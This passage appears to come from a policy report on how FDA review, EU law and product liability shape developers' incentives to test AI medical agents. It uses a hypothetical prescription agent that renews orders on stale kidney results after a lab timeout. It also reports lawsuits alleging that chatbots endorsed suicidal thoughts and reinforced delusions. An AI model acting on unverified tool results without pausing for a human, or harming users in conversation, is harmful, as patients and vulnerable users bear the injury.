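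More clinical testing would not necessarily expose the prescription fault. The agent would pass a retrospective study, because its stored records would come from a database that always responds. A prospective study, which follows new patients in real clinics, would have about a 99% chance of including at least one timeout if it covered 900 renewals, but only about a 4% chance of including an injury. Researchers would probably report that the agent was safe if they counted injured patients, but would probably find the fault within weeks if they checked the date of each result the agent used.

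### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Once a device is on sale, its maker must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same duty covers malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices, where many renewals happen, do not. A report is not a legal admission that the device was to blame, which slightly reduces the legal risk of knowing about a fault. But the duty begins only when the maker learns of a problem, so a developer that keeps no record of failed laboratory requests will have nothing to report.

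The reports that do arrive are often hard to use. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while another 148 contained too little information to tell. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) concluded that the reporting system cannot properly assess the safety of AI devices. One reason is that its categories are better suited to broken parts than to a model that becomes less accurate because its patients have changed. A clinic reporting a problem with the prescription agent would probably describe it as a known side effect of the drug.

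Recalls give a rough measure of what review before sale missed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

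After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the team found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Another explanation is that large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them. Because a fault has to be found before it can lead to a recall, a company that doesn't look for faults may have no recalls even if its devices are faulty.

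The link with validation is also less certain than it looks from the 2.8 figure. Among 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, those with no information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the *JAMA Health Forum* study by Lee and colleagues. The study also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

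For agents, that omission matters because a developer can repair software remotely without announcing it. Under device law, a company that changes a device already in use to reduce a risk to health generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days, even if no devices are returned. This gives people already harmed some chance of finding out about the risk. But the notice may also lead to claims, and Ben-Shahar's model of recalls shows how the prospect of claims can discourage a company from investigating.

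Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies further data. That would give companies a stronger incentive to collect data than another reporting duty would, because a company without the data could no longer sell its product.

### Software that escapes review: the Epic sepsis model

Some medical software never goes through review by a device regulator. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

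*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The study also measured how often the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, a standard measure of accuracy. The result was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing.

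Researchers at a customer found the problem by testing the model at a new site, after it had spread widely. FDA review might have found it earlier, but that isn't guaranteed, because Wu and colleagues found no multi-site testing in most of the summaries of cleared devices they read.

The FDA has since said that it regards software that alerts staff to possible sepsis as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some other decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

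In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules against a tool that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency similarly eased its approach to wellness products, including some that measure blood glucose.

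A prescription agent that acts alone cannot use the decision-support exemption, because it makes no recommendation to a professional. But its developer could add a screen on which a nurse practitioner approves each renewal, and then argue that the agent only gives advice. If that argument succeeded, the timeout fault would remain, but no regulator would be looking for it. The outcome should depend on whether the screen lets the nurse check the basis for the renewal, for example by showing the date of the laboratory result. An agent whose screen showed only "kidney function normal" should fail the exemption's last condition.

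### Changes after clearance, and a supplier that replaces the model

A company that changes a cleared device must file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The company decides this itself and records its reasons. A change that only brings software back to its cleared specification usually needs no new filing. A developer whose specification already required a recent result could therefore repair the timeout fault quickly, but one whose specification had no such requirement might need a new submission. If that added $0.3m to the cost of repair, the share of harm at which the original $0.4m test pays would rise from 43% to 49%. A strict rule on changes therefore slightly weakens the developer's incentive to look for faults.

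Predetermined change control plans reduce that burden. The developer lists in its original application the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without asking again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, some years before Congress authorised them. A consultant at Innolitics, a firm that helps companies through FDA review, calls the plans "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". A plan for the prescription agent could cover new dosing limits or a retrained model. How well it protected patients from a faulty update would depend on its tests, which would need to include the forced timeout.

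These plans assume that the developer decides when its device changes, but the company that owns the prescription agent's language model may update or retire it on its own schedule. Suppose the old model stopped and requested help when a tool failed, while the new one continues the task with whatever result it can find. The product would then have the timeout fault even though the agent developer had not changed its code.

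The FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, including the supplier's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked in August 2026 for advice on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A contract could fix the model's version for a set period and require notice before it changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to rerun a standard test every night, in case a supplier changes the model without notice. This would catch a general drop in accuracy, but it would catch the timeout fault only if the test also switched off the laboratory system.

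The FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which a model developer could confidentially describe its model's architecture, training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier with thousands of customers outside medicine may see little reason to tell a regulator about its model's weaknesses, although device makers might prefer to buy from a supplier that did.

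### Generative and agentic devices in late 2026

The FDA set out these ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. It is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, says in its report *GenAI* that the paper had drawn more than 500 comments by early November. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

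The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis runs from giving information, through directing someone's action, to acting under supervision and then acting alone. The other measures the consequences of a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prescribing medication among the agency's examples of fully autonomous action. The FDA would place an agent that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection lower on the grid than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Developers could not lower a device's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to instructions that still direct the patient.

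Testing would resemble how clinicians are examined, and some scholars would go further and replace device review with licences. A device would first face standard tests of its knowledge, safety and reliability, then some form of check in realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten areas for the standard tests. One covers dosing for patients with poor kidney function. Another checks whether agents recognise tool errors and pause for a human before taking an irreversible action. A developer that ran that test properly would find the prescription agent's fault. Nothing currently requires developers to run it because, according to Covington, the FDA has proposed no separate framework for agents.

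The most consequential question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring continues and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The exchange also spares companies a large expense before they have any income. Innolitics sells this kind of regulatory work, but its argument is persuasive for agents because their tools and models change often. If independent clinicians reviewed 500 real renewals, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including a timeout. The clinicians would spot the fault if they could see the date of each result.

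Under this exchange, patients take the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a developer whose past customers may sue has more reason to avoid looking for problems. The exchange would therefore need monitoring that the developer could not quietly weaken, with reviewers independent of the developer. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to go through with it.

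### European duties after the delay

In the European Union, the prescription agent would fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Under the first, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system that needs this assessment as a medical device is automatically "high-risk" under the AI Act. Device makers had lobbied for a single set of rules, but lawmakers refused.

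The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, technical documents, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The robustness duty comes closest to covering the timeout fault. It requires these systems to withstand, as far as possible, errors and faults in their operating environment, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Logging each tool call would help investigators by showing that the laboratory had not answered.

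None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026, the EU published an amending regulation that delayed the start date for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems outside such products, for example in recruitment, have until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, each developer has to decide what "robust" means for an agent whose tools can fail.

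The assessors may not be ready either. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, complains that lawmakers let almost two years pass without setting up the procedures for authorising its members under the AI Act. The duties might also be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from such testing, but the uncertainty also affects companies deciding now whether to invest in compliance.

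### Can an intended use describe a general agent?

Device review assumes that a developer can say in advance what its product is for. DiAngelo (2024) argued in *What does the advent of generative AI mean* that generative AI may make the FDA's framework unworkable for this reason. A retinal scanner does one thing, but an agent that can read records, write messages and use a browser might renew a prescription, advise on a rash and dispute an insurance bill in the same hour. Its developer could not list every use in advance or test them all.

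The usual reply is that the developer can narrow the agent. It can limit the agent to three tools and 20 drugs, for example, and test whether users can persuade it to exceed those limits. It can also take the most dangerous decisions away from the language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025, as using a language model to talk to the patient and a fixed protocol to determine the treatment. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Even if UpDoc is an exception, it is a very limited test of whether device review can handle agents.

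Narrowing an agent's task makes hidden faults easier to find. The prescription agent needs only three tool calls, to the patient's record, the laboratory and the pharmacy. Each call can succeed, return an error or time out, so there are 27 possible patterns, compared with 59,049 for ten calls. A developer can test all 27 in an afternoon. The timeout fault would appear in any pattern where the record opens and the laboratory call times out. A fixed rule that rejects results older than 90 days would then stop it, regardless of the language model's output.

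So the objection is right about general agents but doesn't rule out device review for deliberately restricted ones. A restricted agent does less, though, and customers may prefer a general one. A developer can also avoid review by declaring no medical purpose, because the FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such. Clinic staff might start using a general office assistant to prepare renewals. If its developer never described it as a medical product, nobody will have asked what it does when the laboratory doesn't respond.

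## Product liability: who pays when software is defective

Unlike device regulation, product liability doesn't depend on what a developer says its software is for. An injured patient can sue a company that never sought regulatory approval, but in the United States the patient first has to persuade a court that software is a product.

### Why American courts left software out

American product liability law developed around physical objects. Many state courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. A later edition defines a product as tangible property, but also includes things such as electricity when people distribute and use them in a similar way. Software is hard to classify because customers often pay for access by the month, which resembles a service. Much of what they receive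 is also information, which courts have kept outside strict liability, partly to protect free speech.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and earlier courts had treated as products, and suggested in a non-binding remark that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk score New Jersey judges used to decide whom to release before trial was not a product, partly because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially.

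Labeling software a product changes what the trial is about, though the label matters less than it seems to, because courts already assess design defects much as they assess negligence. In a product case the jury looks mainly at the design, while in a negligence case it looks at what the company did and what it knew or should have known. A developer that never tested for timeouts would rather argue about what it knew than about its software. The label also affects how much of a threat a lawsuit poses to the developer. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some people would call the product rules "highly punitive".

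### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The case that did most to change this concerned Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented personalities. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability could not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead.

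Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim had nothing to do with any idea the app expressed. Garcia's complaint concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide, but also missing age checks, missing tools for reporting problems and the human mannerisms that the company had given its characters.

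The prescription agent would pass this test more easily than a chatbot does. The patient would be complaining about the software's design, because it sent an order without checking a date. If the agent had only told a nurse that the patient's kidney function was normal, its developer could argue that the claim concerned information. American device law is also less strict about software that advises than about software that acts, so a developer that adds an approval screen may improve its legal position under both sets of rules without removing the fault.

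The ruling also illustrates the knowledge penalty. Garcia accused Google of helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The judge allowed the claim partly because Garcia alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of an earlier Google model and written internal reports about them. Without that research, Garcia would have had less to cite.

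*Garcia* binds no other court. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case settled before she reached the merits. Lawyers disagree about how widely other courts will follow the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a legal guide, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI an analysis they developed for social media. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope.

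### The suits of 2026

The next test is in San Francisco, where the California Superior Court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine plead strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn.

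By December the group had grown to 33 cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would take it outside product liability, while the families say that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects. The outlet still described this as a central legal question on 1 December. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has made the same argument in a Florida federal court, in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

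The nearest Californian precedent supports OpenAI on whether software is a product, but its outcome favours the families. In 2023 a Los Angeles court ruled that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but let young users sue for negligence. In one of those cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should now extend product liability to such features, which the *K.G.M.* court declined to do. The verdict shows that a claimant can win without proving that software is a product, but the defendant's knowledge matters more in a negligence claim than in a product liability claim.

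In a procedural ruling on 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over a murder and suicide, while a related state case went ahead. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two courts may therefore disagree, on closely related facts, about whether a chatbot is a product.

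State governments have mostly avoided the question. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The complaints cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. They also cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its agents were involved with Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Iowa has added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. These complaints may lead companies to test more carefully, or to keep fewer written records.

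None of these cases involves an agent like the one that renews prescriptions. The closest is a suit by a Florida pastor, who says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice that led him to delay care until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Unlike the prescription agent's patients, the pastor knows what the software told him.

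### Three kinds of defect

Once a court accepts that software is a product, the claimant has to prove a defect. American law recognises three kinds.

| Kind of defect | What the claimant must show | The timeout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departed from its intended design | Arguable if the written design required a recent result |
| Design | The design itself was unreasonably dangerous | Strong, because the agent could have checked the date |
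| Warning | The maker gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or could have known about | Available, but a warning does little when nobody reviews the renewal |

A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle leaving the factory, is the easiest kind to prove because the maker is liable however careful it was. Courts rarely treat software flaws as manufacturing defects, since every copy of a program is identical. But if the developer's specification required a laboratory result no more than 90 days old and a programmer left out the check, the patient could argue that the whole release departed from its intended design. The patient could not make that argument if the specification was vague. This branch of product liability therefore gives developers a slight incentive to write vague specifications, even though device regulators want precise ones because they lead to better tests.

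Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test. The test suits a case about a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself, since jurors don't need an expert to tell them this is wrong. It works less well for the prescription agent, because most patients don't know how software should respond when a network tool fails. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that juries should not use the test for technical questions outside everyday experience.

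The risk–utility test compares the danger of a design with the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The patient's case is simple because repairing the agent costs $0.5m, leaving it alone causes $5m of harm, and clinics lose little when the agent stops to ask for help. The test is much harder to use against the language model. If the model confused two patients' notes, the claimant would need experts, computing power and access to the model to find a change to its training or safeguards that would have prevented the mistake without making the model worse at other tasks.

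The burden of proof affects a developer's incentive to test. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California reversed this burden in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer with no test results would have little proof, so California's rule gives developers a reason to gather evidence before anyone sues.

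Claims over missing warnings depend on what a developer could have known. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court limited strict liability for missing warnings to risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer therefore can't plead ignorance of a danger that somebody else could have found. The developer might add a line to the manual telling clinics to check dates, which costs almost nothing. But many courts will not accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. That rule makes sense here because the agent sends renewals that no clinician reads.

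### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has legislated that software is a product for liability purposes, a question American courts are still arguing about. Lawyers disputed whether the EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, covered software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity is exempt.

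Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours, as a health column advised, when the author had meant minutes. An agent that sends a renewal does more than publish information, so its developer could not rely on that case, but a developer whose software only writes advice will probably try to.

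Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Because a directive binds governments and not companies, a patient in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on the old law until the new one passes. Agents already on sale also stay under the old rules, unless a later update changes them so substantially that they count as new products.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can update its agent remotely has that control. If the developer agrees to let the supplier replace the agent's language model with one that carries on after a timeout, the developer is responsible for the resulting defect. This gives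 the developer a reason to keep testing after release, which it would not have if liability depended only on the product's condition at sale.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

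The presumption about safety rules could help the patient even before the AI Act's robustness duty for medical devices starts in August 2028, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of software devices to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. An unanswered request to the laboratory is a single fault, and the agent does nothing to reduce the resulting risk.

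Disclosure alone gives developers a mixed incentive, because a company has to hand over only the evidence it has. A developer that tested and found the fault must produce a damaging report, while one that never tested has none. Suppose such a report raises a claimant's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. In the earlier example, that raises the developer's share of the harm from 5% to 9%, so knowing about the fault and not fixing it costs an extra $0.2m. Presumptions weaken this knowledge penalty. If a presumption gives claimants a 90% chance with or without the report, a developer that never tested can expect to pay as much as one that did, and the extra cost of knowing disappears.

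Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance of the defect is not enough, so a developer cannot qualify for the defence by avoiding tests that might reveal it.

European law takes the stricter view. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the producer knew or what its industry usually did. The court's adviser in that case cited research published only in Chinese in a local journal as an example of knowledge that a European producer might not reasonably be able to consult. The prescription agent's developer could not use the defence, because any competent engineer could have found the defect by switching off a test laboratory and checking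 how the agent responded.

Faults in the language model are a harder case. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which concerned patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions, an English judge applied the defence narrowly. Nobody could then screen individual bags of blood for the virus, but doctors knew that some blood carried it, and the judge held that the defence did not cover known risks. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows language models sometimes misread units could not rely on the defence by arguing that a particular misreading was impossible to predict. The defence would cover only kinds of failure that nobody had yet imagined.

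Even the strict version has a drawback. It gives a company no reason to invent better ways of finding faults, since the company isn't liable for faults that nobody can discover. A company that publishes a new testing method also expands what counts as discoverable, both for itself and for its competitors. For software that stays under the manufacturer's control, the directive reduces this problem by taking account of knowledge that emerges throughout the period of control, so a developer has to keep following the research after launch.

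States may drop the defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg dropped it entirely, Spain dropped it for food and medicines, and France dropped it for products made from the human body. The new directive lets states keep such rules and add new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Without the defence, a developer also gains from research into failures that nobody can yet detect, but it has to pay for some harm that no test could have prevented.

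**Contracts and types of loss.** A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so it would make no difference if a patient had accepted the clinic's terms. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It excludes pure economic loss, which is lost money without injury or property damage. A customer has no claim under the directive if a bank's agent pays the wrong person, and neither does a clinic if its agent wipes its appointment records. Many agents shop, trade or move money, and the directive gives their developers almost no reason to look for hidden faults.

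Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. That leaves time to claim for rare failures, provided the developer still exists.

### The directive the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to fill some of these gaps. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants could have used it against deployers as well as developers, and for harms that the product directive excludes, such as discrimination or lost money, where national law allowed them to claim.

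In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies and victims would now face a different liability law in each country. Industry groups and some other members of the Parliament replied that the new product directive was enough, and that lawmakers should see how the AI Act worked before adding to it.

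The withdrawn proposal would have given some developers a better reason to test than the product directive does. A developer of a high-risk system that had ignored the AI Act's robustness duty might have had to prove that this didn't cause the injury. The effect would have been limited, because the claimant would first have had to show the breach, which a patient who doesn't know that an AI system was involved cannot do. But the proposal would have made claims under national law easier to prove for people who lost money because of an agent. Neither the AI Act nor the product directive gives them a claim for damages.

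### Two American drafts

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal product liability law for AI. Their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and supplying an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, including terms between a developer and a deployer. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

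Its most original rule makes the deployer owe whatever the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The rule addresses a real risk, since Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after facing several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Under the senators' rule, a clinic that bought the prescription agent from a company with $1m could have to pay most of a $5m damages award. The clinic would therefore have good reason to ask for test results or proof of insurance before signing. A large hospital group could evaluate what it received, but a clinic with two doctors might buy the agent without being able to do so.

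If the developer can pay, and the clinic has neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused the agent, the court would drop the clinic from the case. The developer would then pay the whole award under the Act, though the clinic might still face a malpractice claim.

The Act would discourage testing by covering harm that occurred before Congress passed it. New liability for past injuries cannot improve tests that developers have already run or skipped, but it can make a company more reluctant to investigate an agent already in use, as in Ben-Shahar's model of recalls.

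The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for American states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify "frontier" models as products. These are models that can work across several domains and could cause death or serious harm if run without meaningful human control. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model had behaved unexpectedly. Contract terms that made customers cover a frontier developer's liability would be void.

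The draft deals with testing more directly than the AI LEAD summary or the EU directive. A court deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider whether the developer's tests before release were reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. It would look at whether the developer checked human controls under realistic conditions, not only in a sandbox, and tested again after a change in configuration. The developer would have to keep its test results for six years. If it could not produce them, the court could infer against the developer on any point to which they were relevant.

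That last rule closes the gap in the EU's disclosure rule, because a developer that never tested would also have no records to show. Knowing about a risk could still count against a developer, since it must also record any decision to release a model despite a known risk. But a company that tested, found a fault and repaired it would have the best records to show.

The bill would still do little about the timeout fault. It excludes models built and used only for a single, well-defined task, and it makes deployers liable only when the frontier model is defective. The underlying language model might be a frontier model, but the missing date check is in the agent developer's code. A court could find nothing wrong with the model, and the patient would again have to rely on ordinary state law.

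Congress may go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. If criminal liability depended on what makers or users knew about the risks, it would penalize that knowledge more than any other rule would.

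The invented figures for the prescription agent illustrate how much such reforms could achieve. As before, the developer repairs a known fault at a share of 10%, buys the test aimed at timeouts at about 14%, and buys the broad test at about 43%. Each row of the table adds one change to the row before.

| Change | Developer's share of harm | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Neither tests nor repairs |
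| Claimants win 90% of cases, up from 50% | 9% | Neither tests nor repairs |
| The developer pays the whole award, not half | 18% | Buys the targeted test |
| Every injured patient learns of the agent's role, not half | 36% | Buys the targeted test |
| 60% of those patients sue, up from 40% | 54% | Would buy even the broad test |

Rules on proof and on dividing damages make it worth paying to search for a failure that an engineer has already identified, but not to search broadly for failures nobody has identified. A broad search would be worth paying for only if patients found out what had happened to them, and none of these laws would require a clinic to tell a patient that an agent had used an old result.

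### What aircraft and implants reveal

Evidence on whether product liability makes products safer is mixed, and the best studies concern physical goods. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protected manufacturers from most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) uses this age limit to compare aircraft old enough for the protection to apply with newer ones.

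Accidents fell by roughly 14% when manufacturers' liability for old aircraft ended, although a rise would be expected if liability had been keeping those aircraft safe. The study's explanation is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. Once owners and pilots could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, they took more precautions, such as flying less at night and filing flight plans.

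The result applies poorly to the prescription agent. A pilot can decide not to fly in bad weather, but a patient has no control over how software handles a timeout. Clinics are more like pilots because they can choose what to delegate and can audit the results, so some liability for clinics may be useful. The study also concerns aircraft sold at least 18 years earlier, so it provides little evidence about whether the prospect of liability leads a company to test a new design. Even for these older aircraft, Congress kept manufacturers liable to people outside the aircraft, who could take no precautions, and to victims when the manufacturer had knowingly concealed safety information from the regulator.

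*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines how lawsuits over jaw implants affected innovation. Vitek, a small company, made the implants with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents from the material in each implant. DuPont won most of the cases at great expense and then stopped supplying material for permanent implants. Other suppliers also withdrew.

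Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after this increase in risk. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly. The suppliers' risk of liability had reduced innovation by their customers. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

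A model developer could be in DuPont's position. If it earned $20,000 a year from the prescription agent and faced a share of $5m in harm, it might ban medical uses rather than pay to test them. The Future of Life Institute's draft increases that risk because, if the model was defective, claimants could recover the full loss from any company in the chain whose conduct helped to cause it. The EU directive reduces the risk because the maker of a component is not liable when the defect lies in the design of the finished product. Under the directive, liability for the timeout fault would fall on the agent developer, which is best placed to run the test.

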